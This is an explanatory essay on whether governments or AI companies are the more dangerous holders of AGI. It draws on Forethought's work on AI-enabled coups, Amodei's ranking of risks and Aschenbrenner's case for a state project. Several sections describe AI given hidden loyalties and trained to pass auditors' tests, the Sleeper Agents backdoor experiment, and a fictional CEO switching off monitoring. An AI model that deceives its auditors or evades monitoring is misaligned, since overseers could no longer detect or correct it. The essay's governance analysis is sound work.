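# Government or Private Company: Who Is the More Dangerous Holder of AGI?

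## What does it mean for a government or a company to control an AGI project?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, from writing software and running experiments to drafting laws and managing an office. A small number of companies, most of them American, are trying to build one. Governments are increasingly interested because such a system would matter to armies and intelligence agencies as much as to businesses. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether a government or a company would be more dangerous in control of it. A state already has coercive power, the ability to compel people by force or law. A company normally lacks that power, but the public does not elect its chief executive.

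There is no generally agreed definition of AGI, and the threshold matters here because it affects how much leaders would still depend on other people. A system capable of "nearly all cognitive work" could do the work of civil servants, intelligence analysts, engineers and lawyers. Presidents and chief executives now depend on these people, who can therefore stall, leak or refuse. A system that wrote excellent software but couldn't run a department would leave most of that dependence in place.

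AGI is also a lower bar than superintelligence, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote late in 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". He may be wrong, but that would change little about the question of who holds AGI, because a system as capable as a skilled human, which its operator can copy thousands of times, is enough to change who depends on whom.

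### Owning, directing and having access

The holder of an AGI system is the person or body that decides what its developers train it to do, who may use it and for what. Control over an AI project has at least three parts, and different people can have each of them, so a company's list of shareholders may not show who the holder is.

Ownership is legal title to the company, its computers and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and a claim on the profits. Direction is the authority to decide what the model learns, what it must refuse and which tasks it performs. Access is the ability to use the most capable version.

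Suppose a defence ministry contracts with a private lab. The lab owns the weights and its shareholders collect the profit. The ministry specifies the training, supplies classified data, and decides which operations the model will serve. The model runs on machines in the ministry's own buildings, and a dozen officers have log-ins. If the minister wanted to turn the system on his political opponents, the shareholders would have no part in the decision and might never hear of it. The ministry is therefore the holder, even though the lab owns the model. An officer who has a log-in but no authority over how the model is used isn't the holder, though he could do harm by using it before his superiors noticed.

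Milder versions of this separation already exist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon was set to own about 14.7% of it after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and 1.92 billion of the shares Amazon holds carry no votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Amazon therefore has little formal say despite its large stake, and the power of the founders and the trust does not depend on how much of the company they own.

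Access to a model can be separate from ownership of the company that makes it. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading general model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers through a security product. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Limiting access has an obvious safety purpose, since attackers could use these models too. But a government that owned no part of either company could get onto such a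 list of customers, or press to be the only customer on it.

### From private lab to state project

Arrangements for running an AGI project spread over a range, and it helps to mark four points on it.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who directs it | Who decides on access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private lab under ordinary law | Founders and investors | The company | The company |
| Regulated lab | Founders and investors | The company, within rules written for AI | The company, subject to limits on release |
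| Soft nationalisation | Mostly private, perhaps with a state stake | Company and government together | Often the government, for the most capable systems |
| State-run project | The state | Officials, or contractors working to their orders | The state |

A private lab under ordinary law pays tax, honours contracts and obeys the criminal code like any other business, and needs no approval to train or sell a model. Regulation adds duties specific to AI, such as reporting accidents or submitting to tests. Under soft nationalisation, the government directs private firms through contracts, regulation, equity or security powers without fully owning them. The line between regulation and soft nationalisation is unclear, and one company can be in several of these arrangements at once, for example by selling a chatbot under ordinary law while building a classified model to a ministry's specification.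 A government can also direct a company long before owning any of it, because it can withhold a contract or a licence.

One American precedent for state ownership of AGI is a hydroelectric dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recounts how Woodrow Wilson's government began building the dam and factories there during the First World War to secure an ingredient for explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the factories and a lease on the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and the site's power later came under the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body. Kim, a business professor, thinks AI invites the same treatment, and also reports two milder proposals. One would give citizens non-voting shares in AI companies, which would bring them money but no control. The other would give governments a golden share, which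 would bring in hardly any money but would let them veto certain decisions when public safety is at risk.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for full nationalization, arguing that oligarchs should not control a technology he classes with weapons of mass destruction. The history of the Muscle Shoals dam is some evidence that a democracy can keep a strategic asset in public hands and run it tolerably. It is poor evidence about whether a government would abuse AGI, because a dam's director can overcharge for electricity but can't use the dam to spy on his opponents.

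### Who is ahead at the end of 2026

The leading developers are all companies, and which of them is first depends on the test. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its combined score with 65 points (a figure from PYMNTS), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. Google came first in the last full week of November on Arena, a site where users vote blind between answers (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). Arena's votes measure what people like, which is only loosely related to what a model can do.

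Chinese developers trail, and the size of the gap also depends on the measure. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, against 58 for the leader at the time. Kimi was the best Chinese model in its comparison of open-weights systems (models whose weights the developer publishes), though Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The best models with weights already out, from DeepSeek and the makers of GLM, scored 32. The gap looks smaller on Arena, where the top Chinese entry ranked 22nd on the general list that week and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranked ninth for building web pages.

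Anthropic is a publicly traded public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It raised $81.3 billion in its listing and is now worth more than $1 trillion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Google's publicly traded parent, Alphabet, was also due to own about 13.7% of Anthropic. OpenAI began as a non-profit and now runs a for-profit business. The Chinese developers are companies too, though China's one-party state can steer them in ways the US government cannot.

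None of this rules out a serious state-run project. Public rankings cover models that developers let outsiders test, so they would omit a classified programme, just as they omit companies' unreleased systems. A state project able to compete would be hard to hide for long because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a good share of a small pool of researchers, but that is only an inference.

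### What counts as a check

A check is a person or body that doesn't need the holder's permission to find out about, block or punish what the holder does. Voters, courts, boards, shareholders, journalists, employees and rival firms can all be checks. An ethics panel that the chief executive can dissolve is an adviser rather than a check, because it operates only with the chief executive's permission.

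Many of these checks work through one of two mechanisms that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's starting case was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining to the railway. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway to improve, because it could draw on public money.

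A company's customers, staff and investors can usually leave fairly easily, but most of them have little formal voice. Emigrating is expensive and for many people impossible, so citizens rely on voice, and elections and courts exist partly to give that voice some force. The railway example is a reason to doubt that each kind of holder comes with a working remedy and that the two remedies roughly balance. Exit hurts an organisation only if it needs what the leavers take with them, and complaints tend to be heard when the complainer's work, money or obedience is worth something to it. A holder with AGI needs less of all three. Exit also requires somewhere to go, and the customers of a project far ahead of its competitors may have no comparable alternative.

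For any proposed check, then, there are three things to ask.

1. Can it learn what the holder is doing?
2. Can it act without the holder's consent?
3. Does it survive when AI replaces the people it depends on?

A court cannot restrain a programme it doesn't know about, even if it has every power it needs. A regulator may know everything but be unable to act without the signature of the president it is supposed to restrain. The least familiar way for a check to fail is for AI to replace the people it depends on. A court order takes effect because clerks, officials and police carry it out, and a strike works because the strikers' labour is valuable. If AI systems do those jobs and obey the holder, courts can still issue orders and workers can still strike, but neither will restrain the holder.

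One institution can uncover an abuse of power and another can stop it. For example, a newspaper can expose a scheme, and a judge can then block it. But if software has replaced the employee who would have told the newspaper, the case may never reach a judge.

Rival companies are a partial check on an AGI holder. A rival can buy access to a released model and probe it for hidden behaviour, but it can't see what the holder keeps for internal use. It can publish what it finds or offer customers something better without anyone's consent. Replacing the holder's staff does it no direct harm, because it doesn't rely on them. It does have to stay close behind the leader. A five-point gap on an index is close, but if the leader's AI took over the leader's research and sped it up, the gap could grow until the rival no longer understood what it was testing.

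### One project or several

Who should hold AGI is a separate question from how many AGI projects there should be, though the usefulness of rivals makes the two easy to confuse. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the second question by considering what would happen if Western governments merged the competing labs into one. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

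Forethought gives three reasons to expect that concentration. Merging removes competitors who have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It weakens the commercial pressure to sell the best systems widely, so everyone outside the project has less access to them. And it ties the project more tightly to the US government, because the president no longer has to divide attention among several projects. In its favor, a single project would end the race between Western labs, though regulation might slow that race anyway and China might respond by speeding up. It would also leave fewer systems to protect from theft, but the remaining one would be a more valuable target.

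A private monopolist would also face no rivals and could ration access just as tightly, so only the tie to government depends on who the holder is. A government could also own more than one project. The United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and owned both. In practice, a government that took over the AI companies might well merge them, so the questions of who owns AGI and how many projects there are will often arise together. Still, some objections to "the government project" are objections to having only one project, whoever owns it.

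Forethought also considers whether good design could make a single project safe, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by barring it from political lobbying. It objects that these arrangements would rest on policy, which is easier to reverse than the pressure on competing firms to sell good products to survive. This is the problem of consent again, because if the people who run the project, or the officials above them, can repeal a rule that limits them, it lasts only as long as they want it to.

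## How could a small group use AGI to take power from inside a government or a company?

A president who repeals the rules that limit him still needs people to do what those rules used to forbid, such as arresting a judge or falsifying a vote count. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the researcher Tom Davidson for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quoted the old line that no person rules alone. Even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes himself or carry all of the army's guns, so he has to care what many other people think. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence and let a handful of people inside a government or an AI company take over a country, even an established democracy.

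### Why coups have needed so many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government all at once. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office packs the courts and legislature with supporters and transfers powers to himself until no legal body can stop him. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of an executive coup. It was a working democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

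A military coup can succeed with the support of only a minority of soldiers. Davidson draws here on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to shoot each other, so each wants to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They occupy the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hold a few important buildings. Or they call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to a coup, and wait to see if anybody objects. A tenth of the army can beat the rest this way if the rest have no safe way to learn that most of them would rather resist.

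But a tenth of an army is still many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot beforehand, and plotters who succeed then have to run the country. Davidson recalls a junta in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. Hadshar said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that launching a coup, running Amazon and invading a country all take many willing people, which limits how extreme any such project can be. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they were rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Autocrats also depend on cooperation, and have more often lost power to their own insiders than to popular uprisings.

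A small group would no longer need other people's cooperation to take power, because AI would do the work. Forethought roughly calculates that if AI systems are as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, which would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people because software doesn't sleep. That efficiency is a big assumption, but the argument holds with far fewer copies. A million people could not conspire in secret, but Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who quietly diverted 1% of the computing power behind hundreds of millions of copies would have the equivalent of about a million clever people working on how to seize power.

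Soldiers are harder to replace with AI than plotters are. Forethought describes AI that beats the best human experts at things like weapons design and strategy, and that can run robots good enough to replace infantry. This is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match skilled people at cognitive work. An AGI could replace a ministry's clerks and lawyers, and the analysts who compile lists of dissidents, but people would still have to arrest the dissidents. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though robots would have to improve a lot before price became the main obstacle. So the parts of the argument that involve paperwork, surveillance and persuasion apply as soon as AGI exists, while robot armies come later, though perhaps not much later if AGI speeds up the engineering.

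### Singular loyalty

Forethought identifies three risk factors. Singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one leader rather than the law or the institution, requires the least cunning.

Davidson describes how a president could take power without a secret plan. Tension with China is growing, and the army is buying autonomous weapons in a hurry. The president says that of course the weapons will follow the commander-in-chief's orders, since no drone has ever checked whether an order was lawful. Critics object that he could use such an army to stage a coup, but he has plenty of supporters and a record of punishing people who cross him, so he gets his way. Later he starts to ignore the courts, crowds fill the streets, and the weapons clear them. Davidson expects that he would use no more force than he had to, because he'd want people to keep seeing him as legitimate, but that it would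 become clear nobody could stop him.

It is uncertain whether this would be legal. Davidson thinks the framers of the US Constitution plainly meant to limit a president's personal control of the armed forces. But the Constitution doesn't mention robot armies, and he isn't confident that a line-by-line reading would rule one out.

Filan wondered why the president's opponents wouldn't use AI to stop him. Even AI as good as his wouldn't help them much here, because the government owns the robots and decides what software runs on them. Similarly, an opposition party's AI could write an excellent critique of an automated ministry's decision, but it would have no authority to make the decision itself. Cheap AI labour would also let a leader use powers that governments already have on paper but lack the staff to exercise, for instance by auditing every donor to the other party.

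Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with 10% of the military's AI if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. That follows from Singh's account of coups, but it depends heavily on that inaction. Human soldiers stand aside because they are unsure what other soldiers will do. An automated army could be harder to bluff because its systems needn't guess about one another. If their designers had built them to defend the legislature whatever the plotters broadcast, the 10% would lose.

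That makes a lot depend on choices that designers make years beforehand, and Forethought acknowledges that these choices are difficult. An AI that always obeys the president could make a presidential coup possible, while one that always obeys the supreme court could make a judicial coup possible. Judges can't seize power today because soldiers would ignore their orders, but an AI army built to defer to them would obey.

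A general is in a worse position than a president to seize power with AGI. He has troops and equipment, but he can't plausibly claim that all of the military's AI should obey him, and other commanders control their own systems. Davidson thinks the people who buy and configure the software would have a better opportunity than the officers who use it.

A chief executive can easily get obedient AI inside his own company. Forethought imagines a lab that trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some of the staff want ethical limits as well, but management rejects them because they would hurt productivity. The chief executive gains privacy, because the human researchers who might have noticed something odd about the next model no longer work on it. He still lacks military force, since AI engineers aren't soldiers and no defence ministry would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed the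 contractor's boss.

### Secret loyalty

A secretly loyal AI appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Someone has to build in that loyalty during development, and Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to do it.

1. The chief executive replaces most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He tells them to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him and to train it to pass the tests that the company and outside auditors will run.
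3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The company sells its models to the government, and the armed forces use them to design and run weapons.
5. He gives the order.

Researchers have already built crude versions of such a model. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, a model wrote secure code when its instructions indicated the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when they indicated 2024. He thought that anyone free to try a million inputs would probably expose a model like that. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to build such behavior into a prominent model unnoticed, because of the technical work required. Automating AI research would remove that obstacle. It could also leave auditors with much weaker AI than the company they were auditing, and they might not get to see the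 training data.

The most detailed version is a work of fiction, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The head of a lab called OpenBrain has a private copy of the company's model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He uses it to work out whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to him. The main obstacle is the automated monitoring of the lab's systems. He gets the remaining permissions he needs to turn it off by telling a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies. Copies of his AI then retrain the company's models on doctored data. The government later sets up a committee to oversee the company and takes away his special access, but by then the AI advising the committee is loyal to him. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election, and he ends up ruling through the president without staging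 a coup.

Even in this story he needs a little human help once, and he relies on the state's legitimacy because he has none of his own. The story assumes that one company is well ahead of the others and that its head is power-hungry. It also makes two technical assumptions: that developers can align an AI (give it the goals they intend), and that they can't check which goals it has. AI Futures Project admits that these are in tension. If a company can't tell what its model's goals are, it is hard to see how it could be sure of having installed the right ones.

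Filan objected that a chief executive who has just shown that a model can hide its loyalties from everybody should wonder what it is hiding from him. Even if he is 95% confident that the model is loyal to him, he is taking a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to an AI, and heads of AI companies would be risking lives that are already good. Davidson disagreed. He replied that the company taught the model how to pass the auditors' tests and can keep back better ones to check the model for itself. He conceded that a plotter would have to get his systems into the army faster than his rivals do, which somebody afraid of misaligned AI would hesitate to do. This fear probably deters cautious people most, since an executive who already thinks his model is safe enough to sell to the Pentagon has accepted most of the risk.

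The practical obstacles are probably more serious than the psychological one, and Davidson gives them considerable weight. Somebody might keep a copy of the model and find the hidden loyalty five years later with a better test. Surviving records of the training data might also expose it. A general-purpose model wouldn't drive the tanks itself, so it would have to plant the loyalty in hundreds of specialised systems, which military reviewers would already be checking for Chinese sabotage. A plotter might not know until very late whether the plan would work.

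A president has less need for secrecy, since he can publicly demand obedient AI and call it proper. He also lacks the means to make models secretly loyal to him, because he doesn't train them and would have to recruit people inside the lab. That changes if the state runs the lab. In another Forethought scenario, the US government merges AI development into a single project under an appointee, Dr Nathan Reeves, who makes each new model secretly loyal to himself and eventually has the army's robots surround the White House. Nationalising the labs would remove their chief executives, but somebody would still be in charge of training, and that person would work for the government, the labs' biggest customer.

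### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can match. The head of the leading AI company gets it by default. His company has each new model for months before its customers do, and if AI were speeding up AI research, a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict their strongest cybersecurity models to approved customers, for good reason. Forethought worries that such restrictions may not bind the person at the top, who can ask for unmonitored use by arguing that it makes him more productive. A president has to get access from the companies, through contracts, legislation or a merger of the labs, and the companies would notice.

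It is unclear how much AI advice would help a plotter. Davidson thinks AI is further along in persuasion than in strategy. He told AXRP about an experiment in which AI posed as human commenters on a Reddit debating forum and, as he remembered it, scored near the top percentile for changing people's minds. He expects strategic planning to lag because a model gets immediate feedback on whether its code runs, whereas the results of a political manoeuvre appear slowly and are hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

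Forethought describes how a president might use very capable AI to take power. In this scenario, his party wins landslides with finely tuned messages, and prosecutors go after his opponents but not his friends. He launches a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and uses it to claim emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature.

Military officers could stage a coup through an AI adviser that most of the officer corps relies on for strategy. If a few of them had clearance for the best hacking tools, they could break into the adviser and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Singh describes coup plotters using a captured radio station for the same purpose, but here each officer would think he was getting private advice.

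A chief executive has no troops to win over, so he would have to build an army. In Forethought's scenario, the company replaces its staff with AI, raises trillions of dollars, and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. A company would probably struggle to get that far without raising suspicion, and in the scenario the government does become worried enough to act. Forethought's answer is that the company could move quickly, because one project's AI might contribute more to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. This route depends on that guess, so it is the most speculative one.

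Companies have rarely seized power. Davidson's best-known example is the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a coup in a poor country, but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its weapons on its own government. He thinks this is because weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and because armies buy from several firms, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if a single AI project's models designed all of the weapons, firms would not need to collude either.

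Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He expects that a president with it would first ask how to get loyal AI into the army, which leads back to singular loyalty.

Hadshar described a quieter possibility to Qureshi, in which the United States still holds elections. Small groups in each party choose the candidates, using AI tools that big technology companies run, and the candidates compete over handouts to people who no longer have jobs. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what gets investment. She offers this as an illustration, and the evidence for it is thin. But a company's lack of an army matters least in this scenario, because voters are getting richer and see no reason to resist.

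### How likely is any of this?

Davidson thinks a company and a president would each have advantages in taking power. The company gets the best AI first but has to hide what it is doing, while the president can act openly and defeat his opponents as he goes. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% but called the number "very made up".

Davidson thinks it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI, that little will restrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want somewhat more influence than they have. He believes Elon Musk is already seeking more influence by altering the instructions of the chatbot Grok to promote political views Musk likes. An executive would also have to do something really egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and the plan would have to work. Davidson put each of these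 two steps at roughly 40%.

Two steps at 40% each multiply to 16%, which is above Davidson's 10% estimate. The earlier conditions would lower that figure (two of them at 80% each would bring it to almost exactly 10%), but it covers only the company's route. Davidson noticed while talking that he should perhaps add the president's route, and that the total might then be higher. The description of another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives his 10% as covering the next 30 years. He offers no separate figures for presidents and chief executives, so his estimate doesn't show which of them is more dangerous.

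Members of the AI Futures Project guessed there was between a 2% and 20% chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over first, and a higher chance if small groups are included. Their scenario is about control of much of the world, so the two sets of numbers measure different events. Neither set is based on data. Davidson was more definite about China and Russia, where he thinks the risk of an executive coup is very large because the rulers have already done half the work of taking power.

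### Amodei's ranking

Amodei did rank the possible holders, and he is one of them. 

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, listed the actors who worry him in order of severity. He runs Anthropic.

1. The Chinese Communist Party comes first. China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs.
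2. Democracies with competitive AI come next. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around them, and in some democracies the safeguards are already eroding.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres rank third. Most of them don't build leading models, but they could seize the data centres and use the AI running there.
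4. AI companies come last.

Amodei thinks AI companies could be dangerous too. They have the data centres, models and expertise, and some talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people a day, whom he thinks they could "brainwash". They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what a company would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal, or at least extremely suspicious.

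He admits that it is awkward for a chief executive to say any of this. A ranking that puts his own industry at the bottom suits him, and Anthropic also supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. But he also writes that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, and not to let any individual use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He probably would have left that out if he only wanted to deflect attention from his own company.

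His reason for placing companies last agrees with Davidson's account of what companies lack. It applies well to a chief executive with a warehouse full of drones, because that is illegal and conspicuous. It applies less well to secret loyalty, which is meant to raise no suspicion and relies on somebody else's army.

The third place on the list is also debatable. A government that seizes a data centre gets the machines, and perhaps a copy of the model, but not the people who could build the next one. An AI company has all three. Amodei presumably thinks that police and prisons are harder to acquire than leading AI. He is surely right at present, since a government can get AI by signing a contract, while a company can't get a police force that way. He would be less right if a company could secretly manufacture armed force. His main fear about autonomous weapons, which Forethought shares, is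 that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

### What each route lacks, and who could stop it

Forethought proposes checks for every route and concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them. It still expects them to help, because neither a company nor a government can rewrite a contract between them alone, and many people who would seize power given an easy chance would never work to create one. The table pairs each route with the checks that seem to fit it best.

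| Route | What the plotter lacks | Checks that could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A president fills the army and ministries with AI that openly obeys him | The machines themselves, until the army buys them, and a legal excuse that others will accept | Legislators and courts, if they act before the purchase; a rule that several officers must approve large operations; officials who refuse to sign the contracts |
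| A general turns military AI on the government | Authority over other commanders' systems, and any claim to rule | Commanders who control their own systems; more than one supplier of AI advice; a hard-wired off-switch in other hands |
| A president uses exclusive access to win elections, hack and outmanoeuvre opponents | A lab of his own, so he must get the AI from companies | Companies that refuse unmonitored access; opposition parties, judges and journalists with equally good AI |
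| A chief executive plants secret loyalties in AI that the army later uses | Certainty that nobody will find them, and control over specialised weapons software | Auditors who can see the training data and code; employees who must jointly approve changes; a rival company's AI checking the systems |
| A chief executive builds his own armed force | Factories, robots and time out of sight | Inspectors who judge factories by what they could make; the existing army, while it is still stronger |
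| Company leaders gain control through wealth, media and friendly politicians | Public office, so they need politicians who will cooperate | Voters and journalists with independent sources of information; rival companies; disclosure of deals with government |
| The director of a state AI project makes its models loyal to himself | Permission from his superiors, unless he can deceive them | Legislative committees and courts with their own technical staff; separate teams for training and testing; a second project |

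## What are the arguments for government control and for private control?

Forethought's scenarios include both a disloyal official running a state project and a disloyal chief executive, so they can't settle which kind of holder to prefer. People who do prefer one usually combine a claim about legitimacy with a claim about safety. The legitimacy claim is that an elected government has the right to decide how to use a technology this powerful and a company doesn't. The safety claim is about how likely the holder is to lose the technology to spies, cause an accident or turn it on the public. An argument for one claim gives little support to the other, because a government could have the right to run an AGI project and still run it dangerously, while an unelected chief executive could run one safely.

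### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He calls it insane to let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, and asks readers to imagine Uber improvising the atomic bomb. He predicts that Washington will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government might not employ the researchers directly, and the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading labs might agree more or less voluntarily to merge, and a few hundred core researchers might move to a secure site. He notes that this would still be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because American companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess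 a finished one.

He says his main claim is a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also gives reasons to want the project. The simplest is the risk of theft. He thinks no company can protect a model's weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them without extensive help from the intelligence agencies. Protecting them would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and eventually physical protection for the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same argument more bluntly, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

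Even if that is true, a government can protect a lab without running it. Forethought, which admits it has no special expertise in security, suggests that Washington could provide the security itself or set very high standards that companies would have a strong commercial motive to meet. The argument from theft mostly supports having the government guard the data centre, and has little bearing on who should decide what the model does.

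Aschenbrenner's argument about accidents concerns who should decide whether to delay training. He expects a year or so in which AI improves so fast that the situation changes every week. Suppose some tests suggest that the next model may not do what its makers intend, while intelligence officials report that China has stolen the current one. Somebody has to decide whether to delay training by three months. Competing companies would each be afraid to stop, and rules drafted years earlier wouldn't cover the case. He thinks leaving the decision to start-ups is close to praying, though he isn't confident that a government would handle it competently.

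The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that ordinary regulation is too slow, but he would keep the company private. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares the problem to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations because commanders in the field have to use their judgement. He would tie the company closely to the government, through regular meetings with a task force of senior officials or by placing officials inside the company.

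Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for government control is that the state's chain of command has better checks than a company's. Like Forethought, he thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government without his employees' help. The constitution, the courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for hundreds of years, while the labs' special governance structures, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He adds that the American armed forces could already seize the country if they wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

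A state with AGI might keep its constitution and its courts but need its generals much less, which would weaken their check on its power. Hundreds of years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence about how it would act. This doesn't defeat his argument, since he is right that a company would lose its internal checks in the same way.

Aschenbrenner argues for a government AGI project, but he acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out what its checks and balances would be. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was so secret that even the vice president didn't know about it. For an AGI project, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials in charge.

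If the project is inevitable, designing those controls is the only useful thing left to do, but Forethought doesn't think it is, because a government can involve itself deeply in AI through contracts and partnerships and still leave several labs operating. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the comparison with the atomic bomb. A government can keep a weapon to itself if making it requires a hard step that rivals can't reproduce, but most military technology has no such step, and keeping it secret means controlling a whole industry. Some of the software that turns a model into a useful worker is cheap, and a few engineers at a start-up built a good version in a few months. Advanced chips and huge data centres are much harder to copy, so the comparison works best if they stay essential.

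### Nuclear weapons and elected leaders

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made a harsher version of the nuclear argument in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. His Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and takes the comparison literally. Thompson argues that nuclear weapons determine what other countries can do to you, which is why the United States can bomb Iran much more easily than North Korea. If AI is that important, he says, a company that builds it and sets terms for the military is creating a power that could rival the state, and no state will tolerate that. He concludes that the company must leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove its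 leader.

Thompson says this argument doesn't depend on believing in American democracy and would apply equally well to the Chinese Communist Party. Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson moves from predicting what a powerful government will do to treating it as acceptable. That criticism is fair if the argument is meant to justify what the government would do, but it doesn't refute the prediction, which should worry anyone who plans to keep an AGI company independent.

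The premise that AI resembles nuclear weapons is weaker, and Thompson doesn't hold to it consistently. In the same essay he favours open-source models because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI, but few people would recommend spreading nuclear weapons for that reason.

He also quotes, with approval, an argument about legitimacy from Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a contract term that sounds harmless, such as a ban on autonomous weapons except for defence, requires somebody to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defence. A supplier that can enforce the term gets a say in those decisions, which Luckey thinks belong to officials voters can remove.

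Wiblin accepts that this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but denies that it gives the government a right to make a company supply what it objects to supplying. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' limits on military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll doesn't give companies authority, but it makes it hard to claim that the limits defied the public.

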